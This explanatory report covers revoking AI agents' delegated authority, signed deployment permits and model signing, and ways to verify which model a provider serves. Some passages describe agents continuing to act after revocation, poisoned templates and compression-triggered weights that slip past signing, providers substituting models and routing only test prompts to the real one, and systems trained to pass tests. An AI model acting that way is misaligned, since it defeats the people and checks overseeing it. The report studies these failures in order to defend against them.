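
Some agents get their authority from more than one other agent. *VERA* (2026) gives the example of a task agent authorized by both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. Older certificate revocation systems cancel the whole credential, which would stop the task agent from working for either. The scheduling agent needs a way to withdraw only its own authorization. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) would let such an agent continue only after it has explicitly switched to authority that doesn't depend on the cancelled permission. Otherwise, the task agent could use the billing agent's permission to finish the scheduling agent's cancelled job.

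The company may also suspect that somebody has hacked the parent but not yet have revoked anything. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) asks whether the helper should then lose some authority, even though its own credential is still valid. A supplier would have to learn of the suspicion before it could act on it.

### Shared Signals

The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for organizations to tell each other about security events. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page, the framework became final on 2 September 2025, along with the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines events about users' sessions and devices.

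The sender, called the transmitter, is often a company's identity provider. The receiver could be the supplier. The receiver asks the transmitter to set up a stream of events, and then either the transmitter pushes each event as it happens or the receiver regularly asks for new ones. When the employee's session ends, the identity provider signs an event that in simplified form looks like this:

```
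{
  "iss":    "https://login.company.example",
  "aud":    "https://orders.supplier.example",
  "sub_id": { "format": "iss_sub",
              "iss": "https://login.company.example",
              "sub": "employee-42" },
  "events": { "session-revoked": {
              "event_timestamp": 1791298800,
              "reason_admin": { "en": "Left the company" } } }
}
```

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of event. One reports a changed or revoked credential, and another a device that no longer follows the company's security rules. A third gives a new risk level of low, medium or high, which a supplier could use as a sign that an agent may have been hacked.

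Agents, tools and services may subscribe to messages about revoked permissions but don't have to, according to Kasselman and colleagues. Any that learn of a revocation must enforce it without undue delay and stop using cached tokens. SGNL, a company that sells access-control software, says each service can set its own policy on how to use an event. The draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues requires a product to support only one of three uses: ended sessions, changed credentials or changes in a device's compliance. A product can therefore meet the draft's requirements while ignoring every message about an ended session.

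Now suppose the purchasing agent has passed part of its task to a sourcing agent run by a parts broker, and the employee leaves the company on Tuesday:

1. The company's identity provider ends her session and sends the event to every receiver that has a stream for it.
2. If the supplier is one of them, it ends her session there and looks for tokens held by agents acting for her.
3. The broker gets the event only if it has set up its own stream with the company.
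4. The event names the employee and not the sourcing agent, so the broker has to work out which of its agents was acting for her. It then has to stop that agent and tell the services the agent uses.

If the broker doesn't get the event or can't link it to the sourcing agent, that agent can keep working until its own token expires. An ITmedia article on Okta reports a more optimistic claim about IPSIE, a planned set of common requirements for business software. The claim is that if somebody hijacks an employee's account, ending her sessions and tokens would immediately cut off her agents at every online service. That would require every service to take part and recognise which agents' tokens depend on her.

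*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a component that holds an agent's keys, listens for these events and destroys the keys when the identity provider revokes access. The agent then can't prove possession of its key, even to a supplier that ignores the events. This doesn't help with bearer tokens, and the broker would have to run the same component for its own agents.

A permission can also outlast a session. If the employee logs out on Monday evening, she probably still wants the purchasing agent to look for bearings overnight, but the agent should stop if the company dismisses her. The company therefore has to decide which session events end which permissions. A supplier that treats every logout as a cancellation will interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

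### Messages that arrive and stop nothing

A supplier can receive a revocation, store it and still accept the agent. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. It queues a message.
3. The receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the agent.
6. None of the forbidden actions takes effect during a set period.

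To test whether gateways could keep accepting calls after a receiver had stored a revocation, Liu and colleagues set up eight gateways on cloud machines, with two receivers that each passed revocations to four gateways. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent both receivers real session-revoked events. They then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored every event, so Keycloak recorded a successful delivery. Of the 225 calls in the test, 112 went to its four gateways, which accepted them all, and the calls created real files and database entries. When Liu and colleagues restored the connection, the gateways refused every call.

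All 30 rounds gave the same result, as did 30 more on a second set of machines. The share was about half because one receiver controlled half the gateways in this set-up, so it doesn't measure how often such faults happen in practice. The results do show that a delivery receipt isn't evidence that the agent has stopped.

Another version of the test used a live agent that chose its own next steps, in 20 runs with a working revocation and 20 with the fault. After the working revocation, the agent made 31 more calls, and the gateways refused them all. With the fault, it made 344 more calls, which caused 145 changes to files or databases.

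Requesting missed events from Keycloak wouldn't have fixed the problem, because Keycloak no longer listed the acknowledged event as pending. Liu and colleagues want each gateway to confirm that it is refusing the agent, and suggest that high-impact work could pause until all of them do. Expiry is a useful backstop because a gateway that misses the revocation will still refuse the agent once its token expires.

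### Short tokens, long access

Many OAuth services give an agent a refresh token along with its access token. When the access token expires, the agent uses the refresh token to get a new access token without the user logging in again. If the refresh token lasts a year, a thief who can use it can keep getting access tokens for a year, even if each one lasts only ten minutes. The server can make a stolen refresh token harder to use by requiring proof that the agent holds a particular key, and it can refuse all refreshes after a set date.

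NIST attributes many serious security incidents to the loss and misuse of static and long-lived tokens. In August 2025, for example, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chatbot, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. The tokens were genuine, so the attackers didn't need anybody's password. The attack lasted about ten days, until Drift's owner and Salesforce cancelled the tokens. Giving access tokens a shorter lifetime doesn't by itself stop this kind of attack if the thief can keep refreshing them.

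Automatic renewal can also keep a permission active after everyone has forgotten about it. An agent that renews its permission every five minutes does so about 105,000 times a year, possibly without anyone ever reviewing it. Even if the issuer rechecks the agent's environment at each renewal, that check won't show whether the company still needs spare parts.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends renewed approval or narrower permissions when an agent gets a new tool, a tool changes, or the agent delegates to a sub-agent. Otherwise an agent approved to read a calendar might later gain access to payments without any change to its code. The issuer should also set separate expiry times for the token and the permission. If a token lasts ten minutes and the permission ends on Friday, the issuer can renew the token automatically until Friday, but then a person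 should have to decide whether the agent still needs to buy anything.

### Work still under way

The agent might ask the supplier to run a 40-minute price comparison with a token that lasts ten minutes. If the supplier checks the token only at the start, the job can run for 30 minutes after the token expires. If it checks continuously, the job fails after ten minutes unless the agent supplies a new token. It makes more sense for the supplier to require a valid token before any step that spends money or releases data, and to let harmless calculations continue after the token expires.

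Cancelling the job is harder once the work has spread to other machines. Zhu and Wang describe a task that has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with a provider. The operator gets confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the token and sees the agent's program end. Another machine then picks up the message and completes the reservation. None of the signals the operator received showed that all the work had stopped:

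| What the operator sees | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| The supplier confirms the cancellation request | An order already in the queue goes through |
| The agent's program has ended | Its helpers and scheduled jobs keep running |
| The issuer has revoked the token | Other machines use credentials derived from it, or complete work they had already accepted |

Zhu and Wang propose a "fence" at the point where an action takes effect. The supplier's sales system would refuse any order that depends on the cancelled permission, even one that had been waiting in a queue. In their tests, a scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that withdrew the authority without a fence. It was blocked in the two runs that withdrew the authority and used a fence. The tests involved no outside providers, so they show that the method works in principle, but not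 that real suppliers could easily adopt it. If a provider can't supply the necessary evidence, Zhu and Wang report the result as indeterminate instead of assuming after a while that everything has stopped.

A fence can also interrupt work at a bad moment. The agent's permission may end after the supplier has charged the company 360 euros but before the agent has confirmed the delivery address. The supplier could avoid this by accepting the payment and delivery details as a single action. It could also give the agent a token that only allows cancelling orders and releasing reservations. The agent's program can also check how much time its token has left before starting an action, so that it doesn't begin a two-minute payment with 30 seconds remaining.

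The right choice also depends on why the permission ended. If Friday's deadline passes while the supplier is processing a valid order, the company probably wants the order to go through. If the company cancelled the permission because somebody hacked the agent, it wants the supplier to stop whatever can still be stopped. If the bearings have already left the warehouse, the company will have to send them back. CAEP lets the sender give a reason, but as free text, so the two companies would have to agree in advance on what the supplier should do.

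## What would a signed permission to deploy a model contain?

A deployment permit, which would cover the right to run an AI system and not an agent's right to spend money, has to describe something much larger than an order for two bearings. Suppose a developer called Example Labs wants to sell a purchasing system to companies, and a national authority has to approve it first. The authority could sign this:

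```
{
  "permit":     "2026-0417",
  "issuer":     "https://permits.authority.example",
  "developer":  "Example Labs",
  "system": {
    "model":         "sha256:(hash of the list of model files)",
    "system_prompt": "sha256:(hash)",
    "cyber_filter":  "sha256:(hash)",
    "tools":         ["search-catalogues", "place-orders"] },
  "evaluations": [{
    "test":   "cyber-misuse, version 3",
    "by":     "Example Evaluators",
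    "report": "sha256:(hash)" }],
  "uses":       ["business purchasing"],
  "users":      ["registered companies"],
  "safeguards": ["cyber filter on", "logs kept for 180 days"],
  "starts":     "2026-11-01",
  "ends":       "2027-04-30",
  "withdrawal": ["serious incident", "false evidence", "unapproved change"],
  "status":     "https://permits.authority.example/status/2026-0417"
}
```

A machine can check part of every field, but somebody also has to make a judgement about each one:

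| Field | What a machine can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The signature matches the authority's key | Whether the authority has the legal power to approve this system |
| Developer | The developer's key signed the model | Whether this company should answer for the system |
| System | The hash of each part matches | Whether the list leaves out a part that matters |
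| Evaluations | The report is the one the authority read | Whether the tests were any good |
| Uses and users | The customer is on a list | Whether "business purchasing" includes negotiating a contract |
| Safeguards | The filter is the approved one | Whether it stops misuse |
| Start and end | Today falls between the two dates | How long the evidence will stay relevant |
| Withdrawal | The status address reports no withdrawal | Whether an incident was serious |

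### How to sign a model

The authority needs a precise way to identify the model, and that part already exists. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature that covers all of a model's files, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The signing program hashes each file and writes a list, called a manifest:

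```
weights-1.safetensors   sha256:4f1a...
weights-2.safetensors   sha256:9c07...
config.json             sha256:e2b8...
tokenizer.json          sha256:07d5...
```

It puts the list into a standard form, signs it and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model stays unchanged. It can also hash the whole list to produce the single value that identifies the model in the sample permit. A user who downloads the model checks the signature on the list, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), says that hashing files separately lets a computer work on several large files at once and lets a user who needs only some of the files check just those.

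The signer can use an ordinary private key, or avoid protecting one by using Sigstore, a public signing service. With Sigstore, she logs in with an existing account and gets a short-lived certificate that links the account to a new key. Her program signs the manifest and records the signature in a public log. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the user's program then checks the signature against the certificate and confirms that the log contains it. The user also has to specify whose signature to expect, as IBM tells people who download its Granite models to do. Otherwise a stranger could sign an altered copy with his own account, and the copy would pass verification.

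The certificate soon expires, but the signature stays valid because the log records when the signer made it. A model signature therefore has no end date, so a permit would have to include one.

CoSAI also wants people to sign claims about a model, such as that it reached a certain score on a test. Technically, a deployment permit would be another signed claim, so the file format is probably the easiest part of the problem.

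### Few signatures, fewer checks

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google has tested automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signs each model as the developer uploads it, then verifies the signature and shows users the result. Users can repeat the check themselves, but anyone who relies on the displayed result is trusting Kaggle.

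Model signing was very rare before OMS existed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted about 1,240 signed changes among the 2.02 million made in 2023 on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. Only 296 of those signatures were valid. In the same year, developers signed 97.1% of the packages on Maven Central, a Java software library that requires signatures. The requirement probably explains most of this difference.

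Nobody seems to have published a count of how many users verify model signatures, but related evidence suggests that few do. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested whether AI assistants check software packages before installing them. In 2,114 trials, the assistants opened signatures or similar evidence 16 times and never verified any of it. This was true even of the most expensive model, which cost 70 times as much as the cheapest hosted one.

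When a company runs models on a large cluster of machines, the cluster can check the signature on the surrounding software before it starts a job, but the model often arrives later as a separate download that nothing checks. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, proposes that the program that downloads the model should also verify it and refuse to start if the check fails. In Kliukovkin's tests, hashing the files as they arrived added less than 0.1% to delivery time, while hashing them in a separate pass afterwards added as much as 53%. The same program could check a deployment permit, though this check wouldn't show an outsider which model the company then ran.

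### Why a hash of the weights isn't enough

A hash of the weights doesn't show how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the hash even if it barely affects behaviour. An adapter, a small file of extra weights combined with the model while it runs, can change behaviour a lot without changing the hashes of the original files. So can a new system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, or a tool for making payments.

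Signing more of a model's files helps protect it from tampering. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that wrap a user's text before it reaches the model. The attack works when the developer signs the weights but not the templates. It fails if the developer signs every file and the operator verifies them all when the model runs, but this rarely happens on sites that share open models.

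Compression is harder to deal with, because many people never run the files that the developer signed. They run a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded collections of compressed models in one popular format on Hugging Face. None included all the information an outsider would need to repeat the compression and confirm the result, partly because the format has no field for some of it.

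Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four of the collections. Using only the published information, they reproduced one exactly. After they added two missing settings, for rounding and for the number of bits each part of the model gets, seven of the eight matched on an ordinary PC processor. A permit could therefore cover a compressed model if it listed these settings or the hash of the compressed file. But an attacker can prepare weights that behave well until somebody compresses them. Repeating the compression would reproduce the harmful model exactly, so the authority has to test the version that people will run.

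A permit that identified only a model's weights could cover two very different products. For example, on 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that only certain US organizations can use it, for approved work.

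The safeguards can also involve other models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the safeguards in Fable 5, the version from June, passed risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. A permit for that product would also have to identify Opus 4.8 and the mechanism that selects which requests it receives.

### Which changes need a new permit?

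The simplest rule is that any change to a listed part requires a new permit. A machine can apply this rule without judgement, but Example Labs would need the authority's approval even to correct a typo in its system prompt.

The permit could instead list changes that the developer may make without asking again, such as compression with particular settings. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't require a new assessment.

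*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes requiring a licence for applications built on a licensed model, but approving them automatically if they involve "no significant capability upgrades". It doesn't define "significant" or specify who would measure the change.

| Change to Example Labs' system | Any change needs a permit | Changes listed in advance | Capability rule |
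|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a typo in the system prompt | New permit | Allowed if listed | Automatic approval |
| Compress the weights with tested settings | New permit | Allowed if listed | Automatic approval |
| Add a payment tool | New permit | New permit | Unclear whether a tool counts as a capability |
| Fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests | New permit | New permit | Possibly automatic approval |
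| Switch off the cyber filter | New permit | New permit | Possibly automatic approval |

The last two rows show a serious weakness in the capability rule. Removing a model's filter may not make it more capable, but it lets users do more harm with it. Mythos and Fable, for example, share the same weights. A list of permitted changes seems the best compromise, as long as loosening a safeguard always needs a new permit. The authority will have to update the list often, because it can't foresee every harmless change.

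An authority may also want to know whether an unfamiliar model was derived from one it has already approved. Hashes can't show this once the weights have changed. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) proposes comparing patterns in two models' weights to estimate whether they are related. This could expose somebody who renames a fine-tuned copy, but it wouldn't show whether the copy is still safe.

### What the published proposals specify

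Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, comes closest to the sample permit. Saparning wants to approve a particular deployment, which includes the model, its data, the actions open to it, human oversight, technical controls and intended use. The system gets scores from 0 to 100 for risk (R), alignment (A), effects on third parties (E), control (C) and auditability (T). The usual rule for high-risk uses is:

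approve if min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ threshold

If the threshold is 70 and a system scores 85, 90, 80, 60 and 88, the authority rejects it because of the 60 for control, even though the average is above 80. A developer therefore can't make up for a missing off switch with good results elsewhere. For safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also meet the threshold.

But Saparning's definitions don't fit this rule. The risk score is supposed to represent expected harm, so a dangerous system would score high and pass. The scale is presumably meant to run the other way, but developers would have to settle its direction before writing the software.

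The resulting certificate contains the deployment's identifier and scope, the policy version, any conditions, an expiry date, its revocation status and a hash of the audit records. It has no field for the model's hash, so a hospital's machine could verify that the certificate is genuine but not whether it belongs to the model on the hospital's server. Saparning also doesn't define a file format or report a trial.

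ControlAI's plan would require developers to get a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and data centres to get a compute licence if they can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. A data centre at that limit would take 10⁸ seconds, or about three years, to train a model that needs 10²⁵ operations. The compute licence would therefore also cover many data centres too slow to train such a model in a reasonable time.

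*Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws* (Das, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, proposes checking each important action just before it takes effect. The rules for that check can include the permitted model version, country, time limit and required human approval. An outside authority would set these rules.

| | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Saparning | Scores, an approval rule, certificate fields and grounds for revocation | How to recognise the model, the file format and how to calculate the scores |
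| ControlAI | Three kinds of licence and two computing limits | What the licence document contains and which upgrades are significant |
| Das | Machine-readable rules and a check before each action | Who approves a system and on what evidence |

### Does any law require one?

No general AI law in force appears to require a signed, machine-readable permit from an authority before somebody can run a model. Saparning describes compliance with the EU AI Act as based on documents and occasional assessments. Das similarly says that AI laws in the EU, South Korea, Japan, China, Texas and Colorado all rely mainly on written rules and records. Both promote technical systems to fill this gap, and neither systematically searched the world's statutes. Rules for particular products may come closer, since medical devices, including some that use AI, need approval before sale.

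The closest equivalent to a signed permission in the EU AI Act is a declaration of conformity. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, the provider will have to produce a machine-readable, signed statement that its system meets them. But the provider is vouching for its own system, so the declaration does not count as permission to deploy it.

US proposals go further. A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require government testing of the most powerful models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan of October 2026 would require federal approval for each high-risk system, as well as a company charter that Congress or a new authority would review every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*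 (2026) notes that her plan is a framework and not yet a bill. Published summaries of the two plans don't mention a signed file that a machine could check. In November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still described US rules for the most advanced models as proposals with an uncertain future.

### The case against permits

A permit can delay fixes as well as releases. Suppose somebody finds a way around Example Labs' cyber filter, and the company fixes it within hours. The new filter has a different hash, so under the strictest rule the company has to keep using the broken one until the authority approves the replacement. The authority could instead allow emergency fixes immediately and test them afterwards. This seems clearly better, even though a hurried fix may introduce another vulnerability.

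Delays to new models are harder to avoid, and people disagree about whether they are a drawback. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes President Trump's prediction in September that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He was responding to calls for a slower pace from the heads of several of those companies.

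Permits also give a lot of power to whoever issues them. Saparning describes this as a business advantage: once insurers, regulators and buyers all require the certificate, every major deployment has to go through one system, which can collect "economic rents". Several competing issuers would limit this power, but developers would then look for the most lenient one. Permits also favor large developers, who can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than small ones.

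Anthropic's draft federal bill would not give an agency that kind of veto. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a developer could release a model unless the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge to stop it. The judge could block a release only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. This protects developers from an overcautious official, but the government would have to notice the danger and prove it in time, whereas a permit requires the developer to provide evidence before anyone uses the model.

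The hardest objection to answer is that a permit can make a weak evaluation look reliable. CoSAI warns that signing a model doesn't guarantee its performance, fairness or robustness, and neither does signing a permit. Saparning recognises that developers may train systems to pass the required tests, and that vendors often choose their own auditors. A hash mismatch would show only that somebody changed a report after signing, although Saparning claims it would expose a fake audit.

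Supporters can reply that companies already release models based on these imperfect tests, and a permit would at least record which tests the authority relied on and who ran them. Other evaluators could repeat the tests, and the authority could withdraw the permit if they got different results. That works only if the evaluators have access to the model and the authority is willing to admit a mistake. Customers may also trust the authority's signature more than the developer's claims, so a bad approval could lead more people to use an unsafe system than no approval would.

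## How can an outsider check which model is running?

Example Labs may have a valid permit and a correct signature on its model files, but a customer who sends a prompt can't tell from the reply whether those files produced it. The text could come from the approved model, a cheaper one, or the approved model with its cyber filter switched off.

Such differences also arise by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a test of companies that host the Kimi K2 model. At some of them, the model's tool use was only 61–72% similar to that of a reference version. The paper also describes a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely words from coming up and went undetected for weeks.

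An outsider can get evidence from the hardware, repeat part of the computation, compare answers statistically or ask for a mathematical proof. The choice depends largely on whom the outsider is willing to trust.

### Evidence from the hardware

Suppose a hosting company runs Example Labs' system in its own data centre. The model's weights arrive encrypted, and Example Labs keeps the key on a server of its own. With remote attestation, that server releases the key only to a machine that can show what software it is running:

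1. A verifier sends the machine a fresh nonce, so that old evidence won't pass.
2. The machine already holds a record of its own start-up. Code built into the hardware hashed the first program before running it, that program hashed the operating system, and so on. These hashes are the measurements.
3. The hardware signs the measurements and the nonce with a private key that should never leave it.
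4. The verifier checks the signature, using a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for the hardware's key.
5. It compares the measurements with a list of approved values, which could come from Example Labs or the authority.
6. If they match, the key server encrypts the model's key so that only this machine can read it.

Birkholz and colleagues call the machine the attester, the key server the relying party, the manufacturer an endorser, and whoever supplies the approved values a reference value provider. The machine can present the verifier's result to many relying parties (the passport model), or each relying party can forward the machine's evidence to the verifier (the background-check model). The passport model saves work, but the machine may have changed since the verifier issued the result.

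Each program must be hashed before it starts, because otherwise it could report false hashes for itself and for everything it starts afterwards. The weights usually arrive later, so the download program that checks them, as Kliukovkin proposes, has to be one of the measured programs. This program can also add the weights' hash to the evidence. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), an informal survey, lists one product, Tinfoil's Modelwrap, that ties the weights to the measurement.

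Most of a language model's calculations run on accelerators such as GPUs, and a verifier can learn little about these from the main processor's evidence. Birkholz and colleagues describe a composite device, in which each part produces its own evidence. A lead part collects this evidence, adds a description of the layout and sends everything to the verifier. Their example is a large router with several slots, but the processor in an AI server could do the same for eight accelerators. The dcolley survey identifies Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell accelerators as the practical option.

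The verifier then needs certificates and approved values for both the processor and the accelerator. It also has to check that the two chips belong to the same machine, or the hosting company could forward genuine evidence from an accelerator in another machine. The chips also have to encrypt the data they exchange, because an operator could otherwise read or change it.

Withholding the key works only against someone who doesn't already have a readable copy of the weights. It can stop the hosting company from running the model on an unapproved machine, but not Example Labs, which has a readable copy because it trained the model.

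### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Attestation also has to connect the approved machine to the customer's request. Otherwise the hosting company could attest one machine and answer from another. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from Apple's devices, is an example of how to prevent this.

According to Apple's text, as reposted on ComputerBase, a user's device encrypts the key to its request so that only the servers it selects can decrypt it. The device selects only servers whose measurements match a software release in a public log, so a server running anything else can't read the request. Apple's code-signing rules block unauthorized programs, so the measurements should cover all the code on the server.

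Apple has promised to publish the software image of every production build and to record every release in the tamper-evident log (quoted in Willison, 2024). In October 2024 it added research tools for the Mac. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that researchers can use them to inspect releases, check the log, start a release in a virtual machine, and modify and debug it. Apple also offers up to $1 million for serious flaws, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*.

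Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* calls all this "verifiable transparency". It is more than most AI companies offer, but Apple still fills nearly every role:

| Role | Who fills it |
|---|---|
| Makes the server hardware and vouches for its keys | Apple |
| Publishes the approved measurements | Apple |
| Runs the servers | Apple |
| Writes the software on the user's device that checks the evidence | Apple |
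| Looks for flaws in the published releases | Anyone |

The log limits what Apple can do with this power. To run spying software on these servers, Apple would have to publish it where researchers might find it, vouch for false hardware keys, or change the checking software on people's phones. Spying software in a release could still be hard to find, because Apple has published source code for only some components and researchers have to study the rest in compiled form.

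Apple built the system to protect users' privacy, not to prove which model answered them. The same arrangement could do both if a permit authority, rather than the operator, published the approved measurements.

### When the suspect owns the building

Birkholz and colleagues warn that somebody with physical possession of a device can attack it in ways that a remote attacker can't. They add that a company may therefore trust a device on its own premises but not the same device on somebody else's.

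Since 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers have defeated attestation on some Intel and AMD processors, and in some cases obtained keys that sign the evidence. An operator with such a key can sign any measurements it likes, and the verifier will accept them.

Both manufacturers replied that the affected products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That is a reasonable answer for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mostly fears hackers and other customers. It doesn't help an authority that suspects the operator, because the operator controls the building and has time to carry out such an attack.

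Attestation is therefore much better evidence about an honest operator's machines than about a dishonest operator's. An authority could make cheating harder by inspecting and sealing the servers. It could also accept evidence only from the machines it had inspected, an option Birkholz and colleagues mention, rather than from every machine the manufacturer vouches for. A key taken from a server elsewhere would then be useless, but a key taken from an inspected server would still work until somebody noticed.

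### Repeating a sample of the work

Anyone who has the weights can check the operator's results without relying on the operator's hardware, by running the same prompt on a machine they trust and comparing the outputs. But the outputs often differ even when the operator is honest. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and accelerators add numbers in a different order depending on how busy they are. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt on a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely word. A checker therefore has to distinguish differences caused by rounding from those caused by cheating.

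In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider keeps a small record of the model's internal calculations. For every 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), it saves the 128 largest values from the last internal layer, which are the least sensitive to rounding. Each set of values takes 258 bytes. The checker runs the finished text through the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and compares the resulting values with the record.

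Ong and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma 2 9B. Across different GPUs and software, honest runs differed in the rough size of at most 28 of the 128 values. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos raised that number to at least 67, and using a different model raised it to at least 125. A limit of 38 separated honest runs from altered ones without error. Ong and colleagues chose that limit after looking at the honest results, which makes the perfect score less surprising, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide.

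The paper reports that small changes from fine-tuning are hard to detect, and that the gap is much narrower when a provider switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. A provider can also pass the check by letting a small model write the answer and then running the large model over it once, since this produces a genuine record.

Karvonen and colleagues close this last gap by checking how the provider chose each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score. In the common method they study, the program adds random noise and picks the highest total:

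total = score + temperature × noise

The temperature sets how much the noise counts. If the provider and the checker use the same random seed, they get the same noise. Suppose the checker's totals are 4.9 for "two" and 4.5 for "three", but the provider's answer contains "three", which leaves a gap of 0.4. Rounding causes a few small gaps, while a different model causes more and larger ones. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly.

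This test, Token-DiFR, detected weights compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits. The tests covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs, the standard version of the test couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares internal values as TOPLOC does and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. However, it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens.

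Checking takes little compute because the checker needs only a sample of the answers. Getting access to the weights is harder. Customers can check a provider that hosts an openly available model, but Example Labs would have to give its secret weights to the authority, which would then have to guard them. Token-DiFR also needs the seed, unless the customer sets the temperature to zero so that the noise has no effect. But a dishonest provider could use the real model only for zero-temperature requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

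### Judging by the text alone

Sometimes the only evidence is the text. This is the usual situation for somebody who buys access to a model from a reseller, who may pass only some requests to the advertised model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution and describes it with a share ε:

answers = (1 − ε) × advertised model + ε × cheaper model

If ε is 10%, an auditor who sends 200 prompts can expect about 20 answers from the cheaper model, without knowing which ones.

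*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for those 20 by running each answer through the advertised model and measuring how surprising it is:

z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Honest providers also produce unusual text, because they use different temperatures, discourage repetition or add their own instructions. These settings shift all the answers together. The method therefore adjusts the temperature until the z values balance around zero, then counts the answers whose z values are still above 3. It flags a provider if this count is higher than normal for the 16 to 19 legitimate configurations used in calibration.

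The test covered 26 ordinary hosts of Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. With 200 requests, no honest host was wrongly flagged in more than 6.9% of simulated audits. The test detected 10% dilution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, settings and substitute. Two earlier tests detected none of it in the settings where the company compared them, though the company had adapted both. An audit cost less than 16 US cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

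These results don't carry over well to permits. The test was weakest against the previous release of the same model. In one setting, when that release supplied a quarter of the answers, the test detected it only 7% of the time. An authority would especially want to detect an earlier version or a slightly altered copy. Ten other hosts used heavily compressed weights, added their own instructions or ignored the temperature setting, so they didn't count towards the false-alarm rate. An authority that withdrew permits after a single failed audit would eventually punish an honest company.

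This auditor also needs the weights of the advertised model. *KBF* (2026) avoids this requirement by comparing a reseller's answers with those of the developer's official service, using questions at the edge of what the model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions it tried and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. Sixteen controls are too few to rule out a 5% false-alarm rate, which would still produce no false alarms in 16 independent controls 44% of the time. The comparison is also useless when the developer is the suspect, because it relies on the official service as the reference.

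*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a reseller may recognise test prompts and send only those to the advertised model. To prevent this, *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the provider publish a hash of its model in advance and log about 1 kilobyte for each token. The auditor sends a request like any other customer and waits for the answer before asking for a proof that the published model produced it, so the provider learns of the test too late to switch models.

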